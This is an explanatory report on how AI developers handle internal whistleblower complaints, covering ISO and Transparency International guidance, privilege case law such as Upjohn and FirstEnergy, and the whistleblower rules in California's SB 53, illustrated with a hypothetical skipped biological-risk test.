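# How AI Companies Handle Internal Whistleblower Reports

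## How a company handles an internal AI complaint

Employees of companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes conclude that their employer is doing something dangerous, unethical or illegal. An employee makes an internal report by raising the concern through a channel run by or for the company, rather than with a regulator or a newspaper. The company decides, within limits set by law, who reads the report, how soon anyone answers it, who learns the employee's name and who investigates.

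Most whistleblowers go to their own organisation first, according to *Internal whistleblowing systems* (Terracol, 2022), a set of principles for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that serious dangers from AI could arise long before a model's public release, when only staff could notice them.

The general procedure is well established. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a set of guidelines from the international standards body ISO, describes four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. ISO reviewed the guidelines in 2026 and confirmed them as current. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published a companion ISO text on investigations as *Internal Investigations of Organizations* (2025). ISO wrote both texts for organisations of every kind. They describe how organisations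 should handle reports, and a given company's practice may differ.

### One report from start to finish

In this invented example, an engineer works at an AI company that has a safety framework, a set of written rules for testing and limiting dangerous models. The framework requires the company to test before every launch whether the new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The engineer looks through the launch records of a model that went on sale last week and finds no such test. Eight people can open those records. The engineer asks about the missing test in the team's group chat, and the team lead replies that the model is nearly identical to its predecessor, which passed. The engineer is not satisfied and decides to report that the company skipped the test.

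The first stage is receipt, and the engineer can choose where to report. People most often take a work problem to their line manager. Terracol wants companies to treat managers as proper recipients of reports, but to warn staff that a manager may be less impartial than a dedicated office and less able to keep their identity confidential. In this case the manager is the person accused, so the engineer uses the hotline, a phone or web channel that an outside firm often runs. The firm passes the report to the company's handlers, who usually work in compliance, legal or human resources.

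The handlers then send the reporter an acknowledgement that the report has arrived. According to Terracol, they should do this within a short, fixed time, and the message should explain how to add evidence and when to expect questions and updates. It should also remind the reporter to keep the accused person's name confidential.

The next step is triage, ISO's term for a first assessment in which handlers categorise a report, set its priority, take any preliminary measures and assign it to someone, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. The skipped test should get top priority, since the possible harm is extreme and customers already have the model. The company can run the missing test that afternoon and lock the launch records against editing before it decides whether anyone was at fault. Terracol also recommends that handlers assess, at this point and at intervals afterwards,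 how likely the reporter is to suffer retaliation, meaning harmful treatment for having raised a concern.

Before the report goes further, someone has to check for conflicts of interest. The team lead has one. The research director who approved the launch may have one too, as may the executive in charge of the safety framework, if that executive signed off on the exception. *Good practices for handling whistleblower disclosures* (2023), by the Australian corporate regulator ASIC, examined seven firms, including two banks, the miner BHP and the retailer Woolworths. Some had named back-up delegates to take over when the usual handler had a conflict. ASIC picked firms likely to have well-developed programmes, so its findings don't show what is typical. *Overview of whistleblowing software*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, suggests having at least two members of staff review each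 report independently.

The company can now choose an investigator. Terracol recommends written terms of reference that set the inquiry's scope, methods and required skills. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, investigators should have relevant professional knowledge and experience, and be free from the influence of anyone with an interest in the subject. For the skipped test, that means someone who can read evaluation logs and had no part in the launch, and a company may have few such people.

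During fact-finding, the investigator collects documents and electronic records and interviews people. The team lead is entitled to a presumption of innocence and a chance to respond, though the investigator must not disclose who complained. If the team lead repeats the explanation from the group chat, the investigator must establish whether the framework lets a team rely on a predecessor's results and whether the two models are nearly identical. A careful reader can answer the first question from the framework itself, but comparing the models takes technical work.

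The investigator finds each allegation substantiated (true in whole or in part), not substantiated, or inconclusive. Findings can differ within one report. For example, the investigator may confirm that nobody ran the test but find that this didn't break the framework, because the framework has an exception for minor updates. Terracol would treat the findings as provisional until the reporter has read and commented on them. At that stage, an engineer could change the outcome by pointing out that the "minor update" included a large new set of biology training data.

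A company that finds wrongdoing should stop it, discipline those responsible, repair any damage and, where appropriate, tell the authorities. Terracol also recommends that companies fix weak procedures even when they have not established wrongdoing. For example, if the exception for minor updates is so vague that a team lead could honestly misread it, the company should rewrite it, whatever it decides about the team lead.

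Throughout the process, the company should tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do about the report, and why. Terracol recommends giving this feedback at each main step and at least every three months. U4 notes that feedback also serves the company, since a reporter who can follow the case may be less likely to take it outside the company.

The last stage, and the easiest to forget, is protecting the reporter after the case has closed. Terracol advises this because some retaliation may surface only months later, at the next annual review or when managers staff the next project. Besides dismissal, retaliation can include a change of duties, a poor performance rating or isolation, all of which are on ISO's list of harms. In the example, a handler might check six months later whether the engineer still works on launches, and whether the engineer's ratings dropped without explanation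 from the week of the report.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

That last check assumes the handler knows who the engineer is. In a confidential report, a few handlers know the author's name and must not share it without consent unless the law compels them. In an anonymous report, even the handlers don't know the name. People often use the two words interchangeably, so a worker may expect one kind of protection and get the other.

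Anonymity protects a reporter better than confidentiality does against a handler who gossips or takes orders from the accused. But Terracol points out that handlers who do not know whom they are protecting find it harder to keep that person's identity from coming out. An investigator who did not know that the engineer had written the report might open the interviews with a question drawn from the engineer's own group-chat message, which an investigator who knew would avoid. U4 concludes that confidential systems suit places where the law requires a name or where the reporter may have to testify, and anonymous ones suit places where legal protection is weak and the threat to reporters is high.

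A person who reports a concern anonymously can still exchange messages with the company, and neither side needs the other's name or address. *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* describes how this works on a typical hotline. Its author, Cameron, writes for NAVEX, a company that sells such systems. The reporter files the concern on a website or with a call-centre operator and receives a PIN and password for that case. The company's handlers read the report and post a reply on the platform. The reporter logs in later to read the reply and answer any questions.

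The weak point is that the handlers cannot know whether or when the reporter will come back. Cameron warns that a reporter who returns to find no reply is far less likely to return again, and the handlers may then have to close a serious case for lack of information. He recommends a fast first reply with specific questions about dates, events and possible witnesses. Some platforms also let reporters leave an email address with the hotline firm, which alerts them when a reply is waiting and does not share the address with the company.

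Reporters control what they reveal. *ASIC gives guidance on whistleblower policies*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, summarises the Australian regulator's position that anonymous reporters may refuse any question that could reveal their identity, but would do well to stay in contact. A reporter can also choose to give their name only to the investigators. Terracol notes that anonymous reporters often identify themselves after a few exchanges, presumably once the handlers have earned some trust.

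### Why AI complaints are harder than most

Compliance departments deal routinely with theft, harassment and fraud, where a law or a company rule supplies the yardstick. Many AI complaints allege a danger and no broken law. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the gap with a hypothetical of their own. A company's safety evaluation shows that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider flimsy, misdescribes the test results in public and launches. Bullock and Arnold judge it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. (California has since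 enacted SB 53, which widens protection for some workers at AI companies.)

ISO's definition of wrongdoing is broad enough to cover such a case, since it includes acts and omissions that create a risk of harm to public safety. But a broad definition gives the investigator no standard for judging the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that where existing laws do protect reports of danger without law-breaking, protection depends on how serious and how likely the risk is, not on whether anyone broke a company policy. In the skipped-test example, the team may have broken the framework and shipped a harmless model. Another team could run every required test on a dangerous model and miss the danger because the tests were poor. A handler who checks only whether someone broke a rule will uphold the complaint about the first team and dismiss the one about the second.

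Few people have the expertise to judge the danger. Bullock and Arnold write that often the only people able to identify a model's risks are those who helped create it. Someone from another department can investigate a harassment complaint, but in the skipped-test case the people best able to say whether the two models are alike are the team lead, the team lead's friends and the engineer who complained. Even a fair-minded colleague may hold shares in the company or have approved a similar shortcut before. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that resolving safety concerns can be a "high context endeavor", and its compliance staff consult subject experts. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), finds it unclear whether those experts come from inside or outside the company. AIWI lets workers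 anonymously ask independent technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. This can help an engineer decide whether a worry is sound, but the experts can't establish what happened without seeing the confidential records.

Small teams also make it easier to work out who filed a report. Terracol cautions that neither confidentiality nor anonymity is absolute, and that others can trace a report to its author if the organisation is very small or the reporter has already mentioned the concern to colleagues. A large AI company can still have a very small group working on one kind of test. Safety staff are also likely to have spoken up already, because such teams normally discuss technical disagreements openly. OpenAI tells its employees that ordinary discussion is often the best place to raise a safety concern. In the example, eight people can open the launch records,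 and the engineer is the one who asked about the missing test in the group chat, so encryption will not stop the team lead from guessing who filed the report.

### Four practices that pull against each other

How well a company copes with these difficulties depends largely on four practices: responding promptly, protecting the reporter's anonymity, using lawyers, and choosing investigators with the expertise to judge the claim. Each is easy to defend on its own, but a company can often strengthen one only by weakening another.

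The sharpest conflict is between giving enough detail to investigate and staying anonymous. A complaint such as "The company is cutting corners on safety" doesn't identify its author, but it is too vague to investigate. If an engineer gives the model version, the name of the missing test and the time at which the launch record changed, a competent investigator can check the claim within hours, but those details also narrow the possible authors to eight people or fewer. Each follow-up question narrows the group further. An investigator can make the source harder to identify, for instance by requesting the test records of every model launched that year as if for a routine audit. This gives the engineer some protection but takes longer.

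Anonymity also slows the investigation, because every question has to wait until the reporter next logs in. Independent review takes longer too. A colleague could give an opinion on the two models today, whereas an outside specialist would first need a contract and access to closely guarded systems. Because the model is already on sale, a delay of weeks may matter more than a modest gain in impartiality. Impartiality would matter more if the complaint were about last year's launch.

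Lawyers complicate this process. They can tell the company what it must disclose and how to preserve evidence, and their involvement may bring legal privilege, which lets the company withhold communications made to obtain legal advice from courts and opponents. But AIWI, citing the National Whistleblower Center, stresses that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the reporter's. Privilege could also keep an engineer who later sues over retaliation from seeing what the handlers wrote. Lawyers who worry about losing privilege may prefer to tell the reporter little and to keep outside experts away from the file, which leaves the investigator with less technical help.

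## What practitioners advise, and the dispute over the role of lawyers

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which advises companies, has published three versions of a checklist for handling employees' complaints about AI. *Cybersecurity and AI Whistleblowers* (2021) covers AI together with data security, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2024) covers only AI, and an expanded version with the same title followed in March 2026. The advice is for any company that uses AI, including to screen loan applicants, and does not specifically address safety frameworks or catastrophic risk. The 2024 and 2026 versions end with a notice that some jurisdictions may consider them attorney advertising.

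### A checklist for employers

Debevoise advises companies to respond promptly, mainly because a whistleblower who hears nothing grows frustrated and takes the complaint elsewhere. In 2021 the firm also explained that complaints about AI sometimes "languish" because they are often technical and few people can evaluate them. It dropped that explanation from later versions of its advice, which is unfortunate because the explanation suggests a remedy. A company can decide in advance which specialist will read a report about biological testing, for example, and so avoid the delay of finding one after the report arrives.

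In March 2026 Debevoise added another argument for speed, based on a US Justice Department programme that began in 2024. The department presumes it will not prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 120 days of an internal complaint, if the company meets the programme's other conditions. The company can qualify even if the employee has already gone to prosecutors. The employee can earn a share of any money forfeited, but only for information the government did not have. Each side therefore gains by reaching the department before the other. The programme deals with crime, though, so it gives a company no reason to hurry when an employee reports a model that is dangerous but legal.

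Debevoise also advises companies to take vague and inflammatory complaints seriously, because ignoring one sound allegation in an otherwise baseless complaint can lead to an official investigation. In practice, this means splitting a complaint into separate claims before judging any of them. For example, an angry message that the leadership "lies about everything" and skipped the biological test contains one claim the company can check quickly, which is whether the test was skipped.

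Debevoise's advice on anonymity became more prominent but less exact between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 the firm advised companies not to investigate who an anonymous reporter was, and to share a known reporter's name only if the investigation strictly required it. In 2024 it made anonymity a separate item and told companies to take "reasonable measures" to protect it. Besides the risk of retaliation, it gave a new reason for keeping a known reporter's name confidential, "investigative taint", which presumably means that witnesses who know who complained may adjust their accounts. But it no longer explicitly told companies not to try to identify an anonymous reporter. "Reasonable measures" should rule that out, but a security team worried about leaks could convince itself that they don't.

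Debevoise has changed its advice on context. In 2021 the firm wanted handlers to use context to judge the complaint, by asking what the employee's preferred measure would have cost and whether rejecting it had led to actual harm, such as unauthorised access to sensitive material. Since 2024 it has suggested explaining the context to the reporter instead, including the costs and business effects of the alternatives and why they "may not be achievable". An employee who disagrees with a decision then at least learns the reasons for it. However, the newer advice rests on the assumption that the company decided correctly, and an explanation given before anyone has examined the claim may only be an attempt to talk the reporter out of it. The older test of actual harm fits AI badly, since skipping a test for weapons risks does no visible damage until somebody misuses the model.

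Debevoise advises that the investigation team should know enough about AI to evaluate the allegations, or have access to consultants who do. In 2021 it also warned against consulting any in-house expert whom the allegations implicate. Later versions of the advice omit this warning, although AI developers need it more than most companies.

The rest of the list is mostly about prevention. Debevoise recommends training the managers of AI teams, who may not recognise that a complaint is legally protected. In 2024 it added a review of confidentiality and severance agreements, because a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation. In 2026 Debevoise told companies to check that they can substantiate what they tell customers and investors about their AI.

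### Where the advice serves reporters too

All these reasons concern the company's exposure to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. The advice can still help reporters, because a company that fears a retaliation claim has a motive to keep their names secret, and fear of a leak gives it a motive to answer their messages. Those motives weaken if the exposure shrinks. The SEC paid whistleblowers nearly $600 million in fiscal 2023, according to Debevoise, and $60 million in fiscal 2025. So in 2026 Debevoise had to give other reasons why the danger persists: the time limit for fraud cases will outlast the current administration, dismissed employees can sue under California and New York law, and AI agents that act with little supervision create new grounds for complaints.

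The company's and the reporter's interests diverge most clearly once the company has reached a decision. Terracol's principles for Transparency International recommend that reporters comment on draft findings, and she would also let them appeal over the fairness and quality of the follow-up. Debevoise doesn't suggest showing reporters the findings or letting them appeal. Terracol would treat a handler's failure to follow up or give feedback as a failure of duty, subject to discipline. She counts any attempt to identify a whistleblower as retaliation, which is firmer than anything Debevoise has written. She also wants companies to offer practical support, such as a different line manager or confidential counselling.

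ISO builds its guidelines on three principles: trust, impartiality and protection. Its definition of harmful treatment includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm, so it covers a handler who does nothing while a team shuns a colleague. Both sets of guidance protect people who are mistaken if their belief was reasonable. For ISO, that means a person in the same circumstances would have held it, while for Terracol it means a peer with equivalent knowledge, education and experience could agree. The peer test suits AI complaints well, because a human resources officer may find it far-fetched that a small change in training data made a model more dangerous, but another evaluation engineer would find it an ordinary concern.

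Debevoise gives more useful advice on technical skill than the other two, which leave each organisation to work out what competence an investigation needs. The agreement among the bodies that set standards is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not work independently. Terracol wrote her principles to comply with ISO's guidelines. When AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy, it used Terracol's principles as a benchmark, and its expert reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, the convenor for the ISO guidelines.

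### How privilege attaches to an investigation

Debevoise recommends that companies consider involving lawyers when a complaint alleges a breach of the law, and adds that using outside lawyers may strengthen a claim of legal privilege. American courts have developed the rules on privilege mainly through cases about bribery and fraud.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent a questionnaire to all its foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other officers and employees. The company told the authorities about the payments. When the Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, Upjohn refused.

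An appeals court had ruled that privilege covered only what the lawyers heard from senior people who would act on their advice. It feared that a broader rule would encourage executives to ignore unpleasant facts and would create too wide a "zone of silence". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit. It reasoned that a lawyer has to know the facts before giving advice, and that the people in a company who know them are often junior. The Court held that privilege covered what Upjohn's employees told company lawyers because they spoke on their superiors' orders, about matters within their own duties, and knew that the company wanted legal advice.

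Privilege covers what people tell the lawyers, not the underlying facts. If the skipped safety test led to a lawsuit, an opponent could still seek the launch records and question the team lead under oath. But the opponent could not normally get the lawyer's note of what the team lead said in the first interview, before anyone had settled on a story.

The next important case was brought by a whistleblower, Harry Barko, who had administered subcontracts for the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR). He alleged fraud and kickbacks in its military contracts in Iraq, sued on the taxpayers' behalf and asked for the files of KBR's own investigation. The trial court ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that contracting rules and company policy would have led it to investigate anyway. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously overturned the order. WilmerHale's *DC Circuit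 Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege* quotes the court's test, which is whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that privilege can therefore apply even where a statute, a regulation or the company's own policy requires an investigation. An AI company could thus claim privilege for investigations that its safety framework requires.

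Barko kept seeking the documents, and the trial court later found that KBR had waived its privilege over them, according to a court document on Justia. In August 2015 the appeals court sided with KBR again, as Common Dreams (2015) reported, and the documents stayed secret.

In the most recent of these rulings, on 3 October 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed an order requiring the energy company FirstEnergy to give its internal investigation files to investors who had sued it. The speaker of Ohio's lower house, Larry Householder, had taken bribes from FirstEnergy in return for supporting legislation that favoured it. After his arrest in 2020, the company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and an independent committee of its board hired its own. The trial court had ordered the files produced because it saw the investigations as mainly a business activity. Debevoise's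 *Sixth Circuit Finds Privilege Applicable to Internal Investigation* (2025) explains that privilege depends on whether the company sought legal advice, not on what it later did with that advice. Crowell's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025) quotes the court's remark that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts", so the privilege also covers fact-finding.

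The court also applied the related work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare because they expect litigation. FirstEnergy easily qualified because prosecutors had already subpoenaed the company, lawsuits followed within weeks, and the investors conceded that it would not have investigated otherwise.

An internal complaint about AI safety usually starts with no subpoena and perhaps no broken law. If engineers compare two models to decide whether to withdraw one from sale, a court could well treat that as an ordinary product decision. The claim to privilege is much stronger if a lawyer commissions the same comparison to find out whether the launch broke a law. Debevoise itself describes the law as in flux, and other countries give less protection. French criminal authorities treat many investigation materials as falling outside privilege, according to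 A&O Shearman's *Navigating Evolving Guardrails For Internal Investigations*, and protection may be very limited in Japan and Italy.

Debevoise advises companies to preserve privilege by recording that they hired outside counsel for legal advice, sending the lawyers' work mainly to the people who hired them, and controlling who else sees it. Wachtell Lipton (2025), another firm that advises companies, recommends bringing in lawyers promptly once legal risk appears. These steps need not exclude the reporter or a technical specialist, because Debevoise also says that counsel can prepare non-privileged versions for wider circulation. A company could use that option to keep the technical findings in an ordinary report that the engineer and outside experts can read, and put only the legal analysis in a privileged memo.

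### Before the company acts against a reporter

Besides privilege, outside lawyers bring what Debevoise calls "a level of independence". That independence is limited, because the company chooses the firm and pays its bills. But an outside lawyer is still less likely than an in-house one to have approved the launch or to report to somebody who did.

Debevoise thinks lawyers matter most when the company is considering action against the person who complained. In 2024 Debevoise said this includes cutting off access to systems and buildings as well as dismissal. At an AI company, cutting off access can look like routine security. For example, the engineer might have copied the launch records before filing the report, setting off an automatic alert to the security team. Unaware of the complaint, the team might propose suspending the engineer's account that evening. The suspension would look like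 punishment to the engineer, and perhaps later to a jury. It might also lock the engineer out of evidence the investigator needs.

A lawyer can pause the process to ask whether the company would treat any other employee the same way for the same download. The general standards do not settle the question. ISO does not count action over a whistleblower's own wrongdoing as retaliation if it is unrelated to the whistleblowing. Terracol would require whoever harmed the reporter to show, clearly and convincingly, that the complaint played no part. A company that can't meet that burden when it makes the decision is unlikely to find it easier in court two years later.

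### Whose lawyers are they?

Groups that support whistleblowers see the same lawyers as a threat. The National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblower Hotlines FAQ* warns employees that hotlines exist to benefit the company. It points out that company lawyers have no duty to pass a complaint to the government and says some have used privilege to hide evidence of whistleblower reports. It advises employees to consult a whistleblower lawyer before making any internal report.

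The centre's founder, Stephen Kohn, goes further in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Don't Let the Lawyers Throw You Under the Bus*. He warns that employers have successfully argued that what an employee tells company lawyers is privileged. An employee who later sues because the compliance team did nothing may then be unable to use the original complaint as evidence. A New York bar ethics committee has warned employees about this risk and set out a script for hotline calls. The risk varies with the circumstances. Upjohn's employees were answering questions from lawyers who needed facts to advise the company. A company would have more trouble arguing that a safety complaint was part of a request for legal advice if an engineer filed it unprompted, through a hotline run by a compliance team.

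Privilege is a more serious problem when it covers the handlers' own file. A reporter who sues for retaliation has to link the complaint to what happened next, and the best evidence may be messages between handlers, managers and lawyers. AIWI found no assurance in OpenAI's policy that the company will not claim privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. In the KBR case, such a claim kept documents from Barko, the person who had raised the alarm, though he was trying to prove fraud rather than retaliation.

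Kohn concludes that it is almost never good to report internally. He gives little evidence for this. He says that most internal reporters never get a response, but gives no figure. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers report internally first, so they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no more dangerous than going outside. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route without retaliation. Kohn's firm, like Debevoise, sells legal services to the readers it advises.

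The conflict of interest exists regardless of that statistic. A company lawyer who learns that the launch probably broke the law must advise the company how to protect itself. Often the best protection is to fix the problem and treat the engineer well, and a good lawyer will say so. When it isn't, the lawyer has no duty to tell the engineer.

### Three ways to reduce the conflict

One reply is to take complaints away from the legal department. Senator Charles Grassley, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected in 2016 to general counsel running compliance programmes because he saw an obvious conflict of interest, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. Terracol recommends an officer who reports directly to both the board and the head of the organisation and, in larger organisations, is preferably neither an executive nor a board member. OpenAI has given its compliance team the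 central role in handling reports. AIWI welcomes this but considers it only a partial answer, because the team's independence from legal, human resources and senior executives is unclear.

A second option is for the board to hire its own outside lawyers, as FirstEnergy's independent committee did. This makes most sense when a complaint accuses the chief executive or the head of safety, because lawyers who report to the board do not need the goodwill of the people they are investigating. However, it does not improve employees' access to evidence. The court protected the committee's investigation as well as the company's, so an employee suing FirstEnergy would have faced the same obstacle to obtaining either set of files.

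The third is a lawyer for the reporter. Terracol thinks companies should tell staff where to find free, confidential and independent advice, and protect anyone who seeks it. AIWI recommends seeing such a lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, and connects employees with lawyers who work for free. A lawyer can work out which laws cover the complaint and help the employee document it without breaking a confidentiality agreement. This is the only one of the three that puts a professional on the reporter's side. But it takes time, and an employment lawyer can't judge whether the missing test mattered.

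None of these changes what the company may withhold in court. To address AIWI's objection directly, a company could promise in its policy not to claim privilege over handlers' communications if the reporter sues for retaliation. Its lawyers would probably advise against that, for the reasons Debevoise gives.

### *Digital Realty* and the incentive to go outside

Both sides have also fought over whether employees should have to report internally first. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, reported that the Association of Corporate Counsel and 270 in-house lawyers urged the SEC to require this when it was drawing up its whistleblower programme. Kohn objected that someone who has committed a crime has no right to be warned that a colleague is about to call the police.

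A later Supreme Court decision, by contrast, gave employees a reason to report to the SEC. Paul Somers had reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior management at his employer, Digital Realty Trust, but not to the SEC. He then claimed protection against retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. In February 2018 the Court ruled 9–0 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). The act defines a whistleblower as a person who gives information to the SEC, and the justices held that they were bound by that definition.

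Employees who report only internally still have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that this protection is weaker than Dodd-Frank's. Dodd-Frank lets employees sue directly in federal court, gives them longer to do so and allows them to recover double back pay, while Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to go through an administrative process first. A well-advised employee therefore has a reason to contact the SEC before telling the company, or at the same time. The National Whistleblower Center overstates the risk when it says that people who report internally first "are not protected from retaliation", because it leaves out Sarbanes-Oxley.

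It is uncertain how far the ruling has changed behaviour. Vanatko notes that about 80 per cent of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first, but that figure predates the ruling and covers only people whose information led to a penalty. She also reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the narrow definition to spare companies expensive lawsuits, while other commentators expected it to bring companies more regulatory action because employees would skip internal reporting.

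The ruling matters for AI complaints mainly where safety and securities law overlap. If the company told investors that it tests every model for biological risk, the skipped test might be evidence of a misleading statement, which the engineer could report to the SEC. If the company made no such claim, neither Dodd-Frank nor Sarbanes-Oxley is likely to help, and the engineer would have to rely on state law.

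### Complaints drafted with AI tools

Handlers also face a newer problem, almost the reverse of the vague complaint, when employees write complaints with the help of AI. According to a 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that republishes professional advice, these complaints can run to dozens of pages, with numbered allegations, legal terminology and confident conclusions that no specific fact supports. The article says AI can usefully help people who write in a second language or can't afford a lawyer, but warns that investigators may mistake polished writing for a well-supported complaint. An AI tool may fill a gap in the story or present a guess as fact without the employee noticing.

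The remedy is to go back to documents and interviews. Investigators should ask detailed questions that separate what the person saw from what they inferred and what the tool may have added. They should also find out when the employee wrote any supporting notes and whether a tool later revised them. In the skipped-test case, a complaint drafted with a tool might allege that the company broke three statutes. An investigator who focused on refuting those legal claims could miss the useful part, which is the engineer's observation that the launch record held no test result. These steps take longer when the reporter is anonymous.

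AI tools can damage confidentiality too. Mondaq's article warns that a witness may have an AI notetaker transcribe an interview without the interviewer's knowledge, which raises questions of confidentiality and privilege. It recommends that companies decide in advance which tools investigators may use and what information they may enter. Employees of an AI developer will often draft complaints with the company's own models. If the company logs this use, it should decide before the first complaint arrives who can read the logs. Otherwise, someone could use them to identify an author whom the hotline was meant to protect.

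### Experience without measurements

Debevoise's lawyers presumably know from experience how complaints go wrong and which mistakes lead to court, so they are a good source on legal risk. But that experience doesn't establish how much difference a faster reply makes, or whether reporters who receive an explanation are less likely to contact a regulator. Debevoise gives no figures on either question in any of the three versions.

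The research behind the general standards is only a little more helpful. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* cites a study by Stubben and Welch, who found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This association may not be causal, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. Many of the other studies in U4's review concern what makes staff willing to speak up, rather than how the company handles their reports. U4 suggests that organisations track each case's outcome and duration, and Transparency International's *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* offers a framework for doing so. An AI company that also recorded which reporters later went to regulators or the press could begin to test Debevoise's central claim that slow answers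 drive them there.

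## Deadlines and duties set by law

Debevoise's checklist and Terracol's principles are voluntary, but two laws impose duties on some AI companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies only to developers of the largest AI models, and its rules on internal reports took effect in January 2026. The EU's Whistleblower Directive applies to private employers with 50 or more workers, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act.

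### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Neither may retaliate against certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or use contracts to stop them from making such reports. Only large frontier developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

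At first, only one company may have qualified. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in late January 2026 and placed xAI in the lower tier. Anthropic had told the legislature that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", so it evidently expected to qualify. The number has probably risen since, because the threshold includes the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run.

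The channel is for covered employees, whom the act defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may use it to report a violation of the act's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

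Those transparency rules matter more for the skipped test. They require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Skipping a test that the framework requires therefore breaks California law, and the engineer can report it as a violation without proving that the model is dangerous. This closes part of the gap that Bullock and Arnold described, in which a company could act recklessly without breaking the law. The rules don't help if the company follows a weak framework. The engineer would then have to argue that the model is dangerous, and a missing test result is poor evidence of that because nobody knows what the test would have found.

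### Updates to the reporter and the board

Each month, the company must update a covered employee who has used the channel on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken, which is three times as often as Terracol recommends. But the act sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing the investigation, so a company could arguably comply by writing "we are still looking into it" every month for a year. The company must also be able to reach employees who report anonymously, which in practice means a hotline with two-way messages.

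The company must send monthly updates only on reports made through the channel. If the engineer only asks about the missing test in the group chat or raises it with the team lead, the law may protect the engineer from retaliation, but it doesn't require the company to send updates. Since most people start with their manager, many safety concerns will never trigger this requirement.

The company must also share the channel's reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this the channel's most important feature, because the board can see for itself what employees are worried about and how the handlers respond. When a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the sharing rule "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director", under Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code as reproduced by FindLaw. On a literal reading,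 the company doesn't have to show the report to the accused officer or director, but it still may. A careful company would prohibit this in its own policy. The exception also doesn't cover reports about a team lead or research director who is not an officer.

Every frontier developer has to tell covered employees about their rights. It can either post a permanent notice in the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

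### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can temporarily halt an action such as a dismissal if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing to do so would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

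The law is less clear on damages. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects this to cause litigation. LawAI is less worried, because the act adds to existing remedies in California and an employee can claim damages in a retaliation suit. It is more concerned that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections, which is too little to matter to a company with $500 million in revenue. The $1 million penalty covers breaches of the safety framework and false statements about it, but not a failure to send monthly updates. A company that wrote its reporting procedure into its framework might face the larger penalty for breaching that procedure, which gives employees a reason to ask for this and company lawyers a reason to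 resist it.

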